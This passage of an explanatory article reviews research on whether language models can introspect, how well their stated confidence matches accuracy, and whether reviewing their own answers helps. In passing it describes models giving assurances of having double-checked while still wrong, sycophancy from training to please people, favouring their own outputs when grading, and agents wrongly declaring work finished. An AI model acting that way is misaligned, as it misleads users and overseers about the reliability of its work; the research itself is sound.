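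Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-criticism. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. By default, the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the internal pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text.

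### What the replications found

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject patterns into Claude, so other researchers have used open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

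When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word. The word they report therefore comes from a learned prior.

Some of the detection also came from a bias toward answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even with one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so bias did not explain the whole effect.

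Models may also detect more than they report. When Qwen and Llama answered "no" despite an injection, the relative probability of "yes" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without one, but later layers suppressed it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that certain features in the open model Gemma 3 27B promote "no" by default, and that an injection can activate other features that suppress them. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

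The ability appeared only after post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, supervised training on example replies did not help, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies did. So preference training, which made Moon's models overconfident, can also help a model tell a disturbed state from a normal one.

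### Why detection may not be introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the injection experiments cannot show whether a model registers that someone has changed its activations or only that something is odd. They added trials in which a prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection.

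Studies in which models seemed to predict their own internal states have also been reexamined. In one of these, a model had to judge how strongly a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, competed in its layers with a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only each model's initial representations of "France" and "Rome", with no access to later layers, scored 50% and 57% respectively. The models' success therefore did not require access to their own processing. This also matters for the charge that AI systems confuse statistical assumptions with evidence, because a model that could report this conflict could warn users when it was relying on what it had learned in training rather than on the prompt.

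A 2024 study by Binder and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a model predicted its own behavior better than another model did, even though both had the same information about that behavior. This suggests privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. But the model had been specially trained for the task, and it might simply have simulated its answer and described the result. According to Lederman and Mahowald, 2025 work by Song and colleagues found that some smaller models had no such access to their own knowledge of language.

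Singh and colleagues set a demanding standard for introspection, requiring evidence that a model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. Their results show that these experiments have not yet established introspection, though models may still have it. A crude detector would still be useful to someone relying on a chatbot if it were dependable, but one that misses most injections is not dependable.

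Training may improve a model's ability to report its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned to identify briefly injected concepts, including some that were not in its training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single set of numbers added to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, without a meaningful increase in false alarms. Both methods teach a model to report a disturbance that researchers have created. Not knowing a person's birthday creates no such disturbance, and these experiments did not test whether the same training would help a model report that it doesn't know.

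## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Users who can't inspect a chatbot's hidden states can still ask how sure it is. In the Psychonomic Society podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Carnegie Mellon University psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer recalled using ChatGPT to decide where to send his opinion articles. He asked which publications on a list had more than a 30% chance of accepting his article and followed its advice, but the acceptance rate was closer to 5%.

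Researchers score such figures for both calibration and discrimination, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Asking for a number and scoring it

Researchers ask a model to state its confidence in words, such as "I'm not sure", or as a percentage. Steyvers and Peters call this the true test of a model's metacognitive confidence in their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), because the model has to state its own uncertainty, whereas with semantic entropy an outside observer infers it.

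Percentages are easier to score than phrases such as "pretty sure", which mean different things to different people. The scale often starts at the chance of guessing correctly, which is 50% for a game between two teams and 20% for an award with five nominees. Using eight sets of questions, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* that the way researchers ask for confidence also affects the result. Scores from studies that used different prompts are therefore only roughly comparable.

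If a chatbot gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 30 points. To score a whole test, researchers commonly group the answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group and take a weighted average:

calibration error = Σ (n(g)/N) × |accuracy(g) − confidence(g)|

Here n(g) is the number of answers in group g, and N is the number in the whole test.

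The usual measure of discrimination is again AUROC, here applied to stated confidence, with ties counting as half. In the table, three imaginary chatbots each answer 20 questions and get 14 right (70%).

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on every answer | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B: 95% on the 14 right answers, 80% on the six wrong ones | 90.5% | 27.5 points | 1.00 |
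| C: 90% on ten answers, of which six are right, and 50% on the other ten, of which eight are right | 70% | 30 points | 0.38 |

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a user spot errors. Although Chatbot B is badly overconfident, a user who rechecked every answer it rated at 80% would find all six mistakes. Chatbot C looks as well calibrated as A if we compare only average confidence with accuracy, because its overconfidence on half of the answers cancels out its underconfidence on the other half.

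Software can correct B's stated confidence by rescaling it, much as Moon did with the probabilities of preference-trained models, but rescaling can't help A, because A states the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

### Before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with nearly 1,000 people between November 2023 and March 2025 on five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying drawings and answering two sets of trivia questions. They typed the prompts into the free versions of the chatbots, as an ordinary user would. They asked for a confidence rating on every item and, at the end, an estimate of the total number right. In the last three tasks, they also asked for a prediction of the score beforehand.

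In the drawing task, participants first guessed what five quick sketches showed and learned the right answers. They then predicted their scores for the next 20 sketches, guessed without feedback, and estimated their scores again. The first trivia task followed the same pattern with 22 questions that a web search could not easily answer. One question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did).

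| Task and participant | Predicted | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawings, out of 20** | | | |
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| **Trivia, out of 22** | | | |
| People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
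| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |

ChatGPT identified the drawings about as well as people did and predicted its score about as accurately as they predicted theirs. After the task, people's estimates became more accurate, while ChatGPT raised its estimate by almost three drawings even though it had done slightly worse than it predicted. Gemini identified fewer than one drawing in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

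Even so, Gemini's ratings of individual drawings had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it gave only about 28 right answers in 600, but it suggests that a model's confidence ratings can rank its guesses fairly well and still be a poor guide to how many are right.

Cash and Oppenheimer think the difference arises because people can draw on feelings of ease or difficulty, which psychologists call mnemonic cues, and chatbots can't. Someone who struggled with most of the drawings remembers the struggle and lowers their estimate. A chatbot can learn from its training text which kinds of question tend to be hard, but that is little help in judging how a particular attempt went.

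The trivia results fit this explanation less well. Both Claude models became better calibrated after the trivia questions, and people did not. This contradicts Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, that only the human participants appeared able to adjust their expectations. People's final estimate of 9.69 was below the 11 they would have expected from tossing a coin.

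The second trivia task covered grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university. Haiku's estimates of its own score again improved, and people's improved marginally. The estimates from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse, but Sonnet's final estimate was off by an average of only 1.5 questions out of 30, compared with 4.3 for people.

Across all the tasks, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of how far chatbots and people misjudged their totals. The chatbots did better in 13, worse in seven and about the same in four. On discrimination, the chatbots did better in ten comparisons, worse in four and about the same in 14, but neither chatbots nor people discriminated well. In the football task, for example, AUROC was 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.60 for Google's Bard (now Gemini).

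The football results also show how an average can hide individual errors. On average, people predicted 60.6% of the games correctly and estimated 58.7%. These figures were close because high and low estimates canceled out, but the typical person's estimate was off by 15.7 points. ChatGPT was off by 9.4 points. It estimated that it would get about 67% right nearly every week, whatever the games, and that happened to be close to its average.

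Good calibration on one task also did not guarantee good calibration on another. In March 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra correctly predicted an average of 6.13 out of nine Oscar results, and its average estimate of its own score was also 6.13. Within three months, Gemini 1.5 Flash was failing at the drawings. The two versions differ, but a user who had learned to trust "Gemini" on films would have had no warning of this failure.

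These results are a poor basis for saying that people monitor their own knowledge and chatbots don't, but they also don't show that chatbots do it the way people do. Cash and colleagues suggest the models may be repeating the kinds of confidence judgments people make in the training text. Their sample is also weak, because a hundred conversations with one chatbot are more like one person answering the same questions a hundred times than a hundred people answering them once.

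All of these models are now old. The researchers argue that the chatbots' metacognition did not appear to improve over 18 months of new versions, but the tasks changed along with the versions, so their data can't show whether it did.

### High ratings on wrong answers

Oppenheimer says in the podcast that an easy question would not have been informative. A chatbot asked for a country's capital will be right and confident. Its stated confidence matters when it might be wrong, and in a professional exam someone needs to catch those answers.

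*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on 237 questions. GPT-4o got 71 wrong and gave 67 of those answers a confidence score of 8 or higher. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave scores that high to 30 of its 32 wrong answers, and DeepSeek V3 to 33 of its 35.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, high confidence scores were significantly more common on right answers than on wrong ones, but the difference was of little practical use. GPT-4o scored only five answers below 8. Four of those were wrong, but a nurse who checked only those five would have missed the other 67 errors. DeepSeek also gave five low scores, and three of those answers were right.

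In the university's announcement, Cash advises users to ask a chatbot how confident it is on important questions, and to treat low confidence as a sign that the answer can't be trusted. This advice is sound but limited. These models expressed high confidence almost every time, so it shouldn't reassure users much.

Asking a chatbot to take more care may change only the wording of its answer. Oppenheimer asked one how to submit a paper to a journal and told it to double-check and make sure it was confident. By his account, such requests produce assurances that it has checked and is confident, but the information can still be wrong.

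### Newer models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested more recent systems on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest wrote formally, calling happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations", and the oldest wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee gave six models the three texts and the three combinations of age and gender, and asked them to match each text to a writer and state their confidence from 0 to 100. She ran the test many times in July 2026, varying the order of the texts.

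Random matching would get a third of the answers right. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the basic version of the task, which gave no information about the texts' origins. The correlations also cover three versions with different introductions or instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
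| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 | about 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +60 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 | about 0 |

*The gaps come from unrounded figures.*

OpenAI's models became much better calibrated in two years. GPT-4o was wrong three times out of four at 86% confidence, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equaled its accuracy. GPT-4o never refused to assign labels, but the newer model refused to assign any in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. Newer models are not automatically better calibrated, though. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy of the six. Lee attributes OpenAI's improvement to what the company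 trains its models to do.

GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to the imaginary chatbot A. Its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer did not indicate whether that answer was correct. The match between the averages was also partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence over all four versions of the task was 62%, but its accuracy rose from 63% to 84% when Lee added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience.

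Most models were overconfident, but Claude Fable 5 was far more accurate than its stated confidence suggested. This was still true when Lee asked for a percentage for each of the three possible writers. The model's first choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true writer only 59% on average. Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence, though it may lead users to recheck correct answers or ignore the model's warnings altogether.

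After many of the sessions, Lee revealed the true writers and asked each model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and in those Lee read, it was describing its own reasoning. But DeepSeek was also the least accurate and most confident model in the basic task. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from its earlier explanations. Even so, its low accuracy suggests that eloquent self-criticism is not a sign of good judgment.

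This is a single-author preprint with a narrow scope. Lee chose texts whose writing style pointed to the wrong age, which makes overconfidence more likely than it would be with ordinary texts. No people tried the task, so we don't know whether they would have done better. With only three texts, the correlations may mostly reflect which text was easiest for a model to place, and they don't show how well its confidence would track accuracy across many different questions.

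Other research is more favorable to the stronger models. Wang and colleagues found that models with better overall performance also had better metacognition, using a method designed to separate the two. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models make strategic use of what they know about their own state, instead of asking them to report it. The approach borrows from experiments on animals, which can't report their confidence but can show it by how they act. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence that they could assess their confidence and use it. This ability is still limited, but the results count against the claim that language models lack metacognition entirely.

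Lee reports that Kaddour and colleagues found in 2026 that agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, are also overconfident. This can affect users who never ask for a confidence rating, because an agent that wrongly judges its work to be finished may stop and give them a faulty result.

### Failing to know or failing to tell

When a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it may have no sign that the answer is wrong, or it may have one and not express it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* calls the first metacognitive failure and the second sycophancy, meaning that training has taught the model to please people.

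The remedy depends on whether the model has an internal sign that its answer may be wrong. If it doesn't, it needs better information or an outside check. If it does, developers can train it to reflect that sign in its stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues did by rewarding confidence figures that matched accuracy.

According to the association's summary of the evidence, people and language models have similar strengths and weaknesses when asked to give their confidence as a percentage. Higher confidence usually goes with right answers, but both tend to be overconfident. Stated confidence therefore gives some information about accuracy. The model may also contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, such as the warning signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

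Both explanations are probably right, but for different errors. Training a model to be candid won't help with a misconception it has learned as fact.

### What readers believe

Most people never ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. They judge its reliability from the reply, which can mislead them even when the model has a reasonable internal estimate of how likely it is to be right.

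*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) measures a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, estimated from its token probabilities. People were more confident in the answers than the model was. The paper also measures a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

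Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. AI graders also tend to favor longer replies, so training may encourage models to write longer explanations that make people trust wrong answers.

People's expectations also affect how confident a reply seems to them. Cash and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to another person who gave the same response. Oppenheimer points out that we have spent our lives learning to read doubt in other people. We can tell that a friend is unsure from a frown or a slow answer, but a chatbot offers few such cues.

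People also trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in the Penn State news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Many people are initially somewhat suspicious of machines, which they see as lacking human intuition, but a friendly exchange reduced that suspicion. Giving people a way to verify the information helped restore their skepticism.

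Steyvers and colleagues instead adjusted the wording of the model's explanations to match its internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, and people became better at judging which answers were accurate. A developer could do this without adding to the model's knowledge. But the wording can be only as reliable as the model's internal confidence, so when that confidence is high for a false answer, this method would word the answer confidently too.

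## What happens when a model reviews its own answer

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to check its work, and a developer can have the model do this before showing the user an answer. The model receives its first answer as part of the prompt, then writes a critique or a new version using the same sampling process that produced the first answer.

To correct its own answer, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. An accountant whose books don't balance knows there is an error, but she may need an afternoon to find it and a few seconds to fix it. Language models can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

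In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's revision of its own answer without new outside information. If a calculator, a search result or a teacher's mark shows the model that it was wrong, the revision is not intrinsic.

### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model gets a share A of its answers right at first. A review then spoils a share b of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

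A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × c

The review loses A × b and gains (1 − A) × c, so accuracy rises only if

c/b > A/(1 − A)

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then reviews its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones but making 10% of the right ones wrong. It gains six right answers and loses eight, so its accuracy falls to 78%. Accuracy falls even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be made wrong, because the chatbot started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If it had started at 50%, the same review would have raised its accuracy to 60%. The break-even starting accuracy is 75%, which is the 30% correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

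Careless reviews therefore do more harm to better models. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a review improves accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than 19 times b, the share of right answers it makes wrong. Researchers also can't judge a review by testing it only on wrong answers, because that measures c but not b.

### The early failures

Huang and colleagues had several models review their answers twice. The questions were school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

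| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews | With reviews stopped at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows how earlier researchers got their good results. Their software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. This makes b zero, so any repair raises accuracy. The method isn't useful in practice because it requires already having the correct answers, which makes the model unnecessary.

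GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems when it reviewed them without the answer key. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options on the everyday questions often look relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model toward them. Such a request adds text to the context window but no information about the question. A user's objection can similarly lead a model to abandon a right answer.

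Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from unfair comparisons. Having several copies of a model debate mathematics problems gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine responses gave 88.2%. An earlier study of a constrained writing task had included some requirements only in the request for revision. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

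In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as putting words in alphabetical order, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the mistake, or recognized that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

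The researchers then had PaLM 2 rewrite the step marked as faulty and continue from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. Using the marked location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates models' ability to correct errors.

Some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting that step can make the answer wrong. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, PaLM 2 made 6.7% of right answers wrong and corrected 43.9% of wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

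Models still had trouble locating errors in later tests. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions. According to the full title, the models failed even when allowed to look at the correct solution.

### The dispute over planning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied planning problems, where a simple program can check every answer. In Blocksworld, for example, the model has to list the moves a mechanical hand should make to rearrange a set of blocks. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 approved a notable number of faulty plans and that self-critique seemed to make its results worse.

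Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested two more kinds of puzzle: combining four numbers to make 24, and coloring a network so that no connected points share a color. This time GPT-4's main problem was rejecting valid solutions. Reviewing its own answers worsened its results in almost every task, and more rounds of review worsened them further.

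Results improved substantially when an ordinary program checked GPT-4's answers. The detail of the program's feedback hardly mattered. Most of the gain remained even when the program gave no feedback and just sent GPT-4 the original question again until an answer passed. The improvement therefore came mostly from reliably detecting wrong answers.

Stechly and colleagues argue that a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, for which the difficulty of the problem is largely irrelevant. Optimists had expected self-critique to work because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but Stechly and colleagues reply that this is a fact about algorithms. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) draws the strong conclusion that language models cannot verify plans at all, and recommends that they propose plans for outside programs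 to check.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since obtained the opposite result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of every action, including what must be true before the action and what it changes. The model wrote a plan, then went through it one action at a time, checking the conditions and writing out the new state of the blocks. If it found a fault, it tried again with its failed plans and critiques still in the prompt.

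Reviewing and revising its own plans raised Gemini's share of correct plans from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. A separate program scored the final plans but did not guide the revisions. On a hard set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini improved only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

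This refutes the general claim that language models cannot verify plans. The earlier failures of GPT-4 may have been due to the model, the prompts or both. But planning is a favorable case for self-critique, because the prompt contains all the rules needed to judge an answer. When a model is asked for Kalai's birthday and answers "3 July", nothing in the prompt contradicts that answer, however many times the model rereads it.

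### Errors that a model catches only in someone else's text

A model that misses an error in its own text may be unable to recognize that error anywhere, or may fail to recognize it only in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1 and says, "The answer is 3." In the other, the software inserts the same words into the model's reply, so that the chat format attributes them to the model, and lets the model continue.

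Tsui measures a blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means the model recovers equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own text. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial questions answered wrongly to faulty steps in advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the 14, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

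Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Some ordinary models then recovered nearly as often as their reasoning versions, as these averages over the three test sets show.

| Model | Right answers after a planted error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version or mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
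| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

"Wait" probably works because it makes a correction a likely continuation. Example replies used in post-training are usually polished, so they rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas typical examples in two large reasoning sets contained 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

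This experiment supports the weak form of the first charge. The models could recognize these errors but often didn't when the errors were in their own text. The 64.5% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. When the models' real mistakes were attributed to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. "Wait" was also tested only after wrong answers, so the tests don't show how often it would make a model abandon a right one.

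Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the working text of several open models and found that the models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected them, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment. The two studies are compatible, since a blind spot of 64.5% means that models still recover from errors in their own text, but less often.

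### Changing who appears to have written the error

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the speaker label more closely. They planted a false intermediate claim in a model's working text, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the tasks on which the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

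Relabeling the model's own text significantly increased explicit corrections in ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, each tested on 30 tasks. On mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B never named the error when it appeared only in the model's own text, but named it in 86.7% of cases when it was presented as a memory entry. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70%.

Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the claim within Qwen's own working text raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Putting the claim in brackets or adding a neutral tag raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, so part of the effect came from marking the claim as a separate item and part from the memory label. General warnings worked poorly; telling Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

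Relabeling did not significantly improve the final answers. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false one, so a model that did not point out an error was not necessarily misled by it. However, 30 tasks per combination could have been too few to detect a moderate improvement.

In another test, Chen and colleagues used tasks that Qwen had originally solved correctly. When they planted a false claim in Qwen's own working text, it adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time. That rate was at most 3.3% when the same claim came from a user, a tool or the memory. An instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate for memory to 70%.

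The method shows that a model's failure to correct an error can depend on the format of the conversation as well as on what the model knows. It is not a remedy by itself, because someone must already know which claim to relabel. It also helps less with models that already check their working well. In a small test, for example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified every error under every label.

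### Preference for a model's own writing

A related bias appears when models grade finished texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries written by people and by various models. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human raters considered equally good. They could often recognize their own writing, and when the researchers trained them to recognize it better, their preference for their own summaries grew.

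This preference can be justified, since a strong model's answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with objectively right answers to separate justified preference from bias. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, but they also tended to favor their own answers when those were wrong, and wrong answers are what self-review is meant to catch. This tendency fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models were worse at grading their own answers than at grading a smaller model's.

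Using a second model as the reviewer may avoid some of this bias. But if both models learned the same misconception in training, the second is likely to approve the first one's error.

### Which models and tasks benefit

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that the strongest of three older models corrected the smallest share of its errors, a result the paper calls the "accuracy-correction paradox." The models attempted 500 school mathematics problems and then reviewed only the answers they had got wrong.

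| Model | First accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were in calculation, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. This is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

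Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It probably solved many of the problems again from scratch and got them right without recognizing what had been wrong. An improved answer is therefore weak evidence of self-criticism.

Li did not test how many right answers a review would spoil, but the break-even rule gives the limit for each model. DeepSeek repaired five answers, so reviewing every answer would help only if it spoiled fewer than five of the 470 right ones. GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 44 of its 332 right answers and still end up with more right answers than before.

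Li also gave each model its own guess about the error's location as a hint. The hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with the hint and five without it, even though the abstract states that the hints hurt all three models. Tyen and colleagues' hints worked better because they gave the true location.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models review both right and wrong answers. One task, SAT, is to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The other tasks included hard reasoning problems, questions from Humanity's Last Exam and word games. The rates of spoiling and repair below are calculated from the published counts.

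| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

*The reasoning and exam questions in the table are multiple-choice.*

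On the logical formulas, all five models improved significantly and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. As in Blocksworld, conditions were favorable because the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer.

DeepSeek's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam also rose significantly, but it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because so few of its first answers were right, and switching options often, with little regard for the evidence, could have produced the same gain. The review clearly failed to identify which answers to keep, although Stav and colleagues describe such gains as the benefit of a second look.

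Across about 23 kinds of hard reasoning problem, reviews tended to help more on problems whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). This is only suggestive, because two language models rated how easy the answers were to verify. In the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

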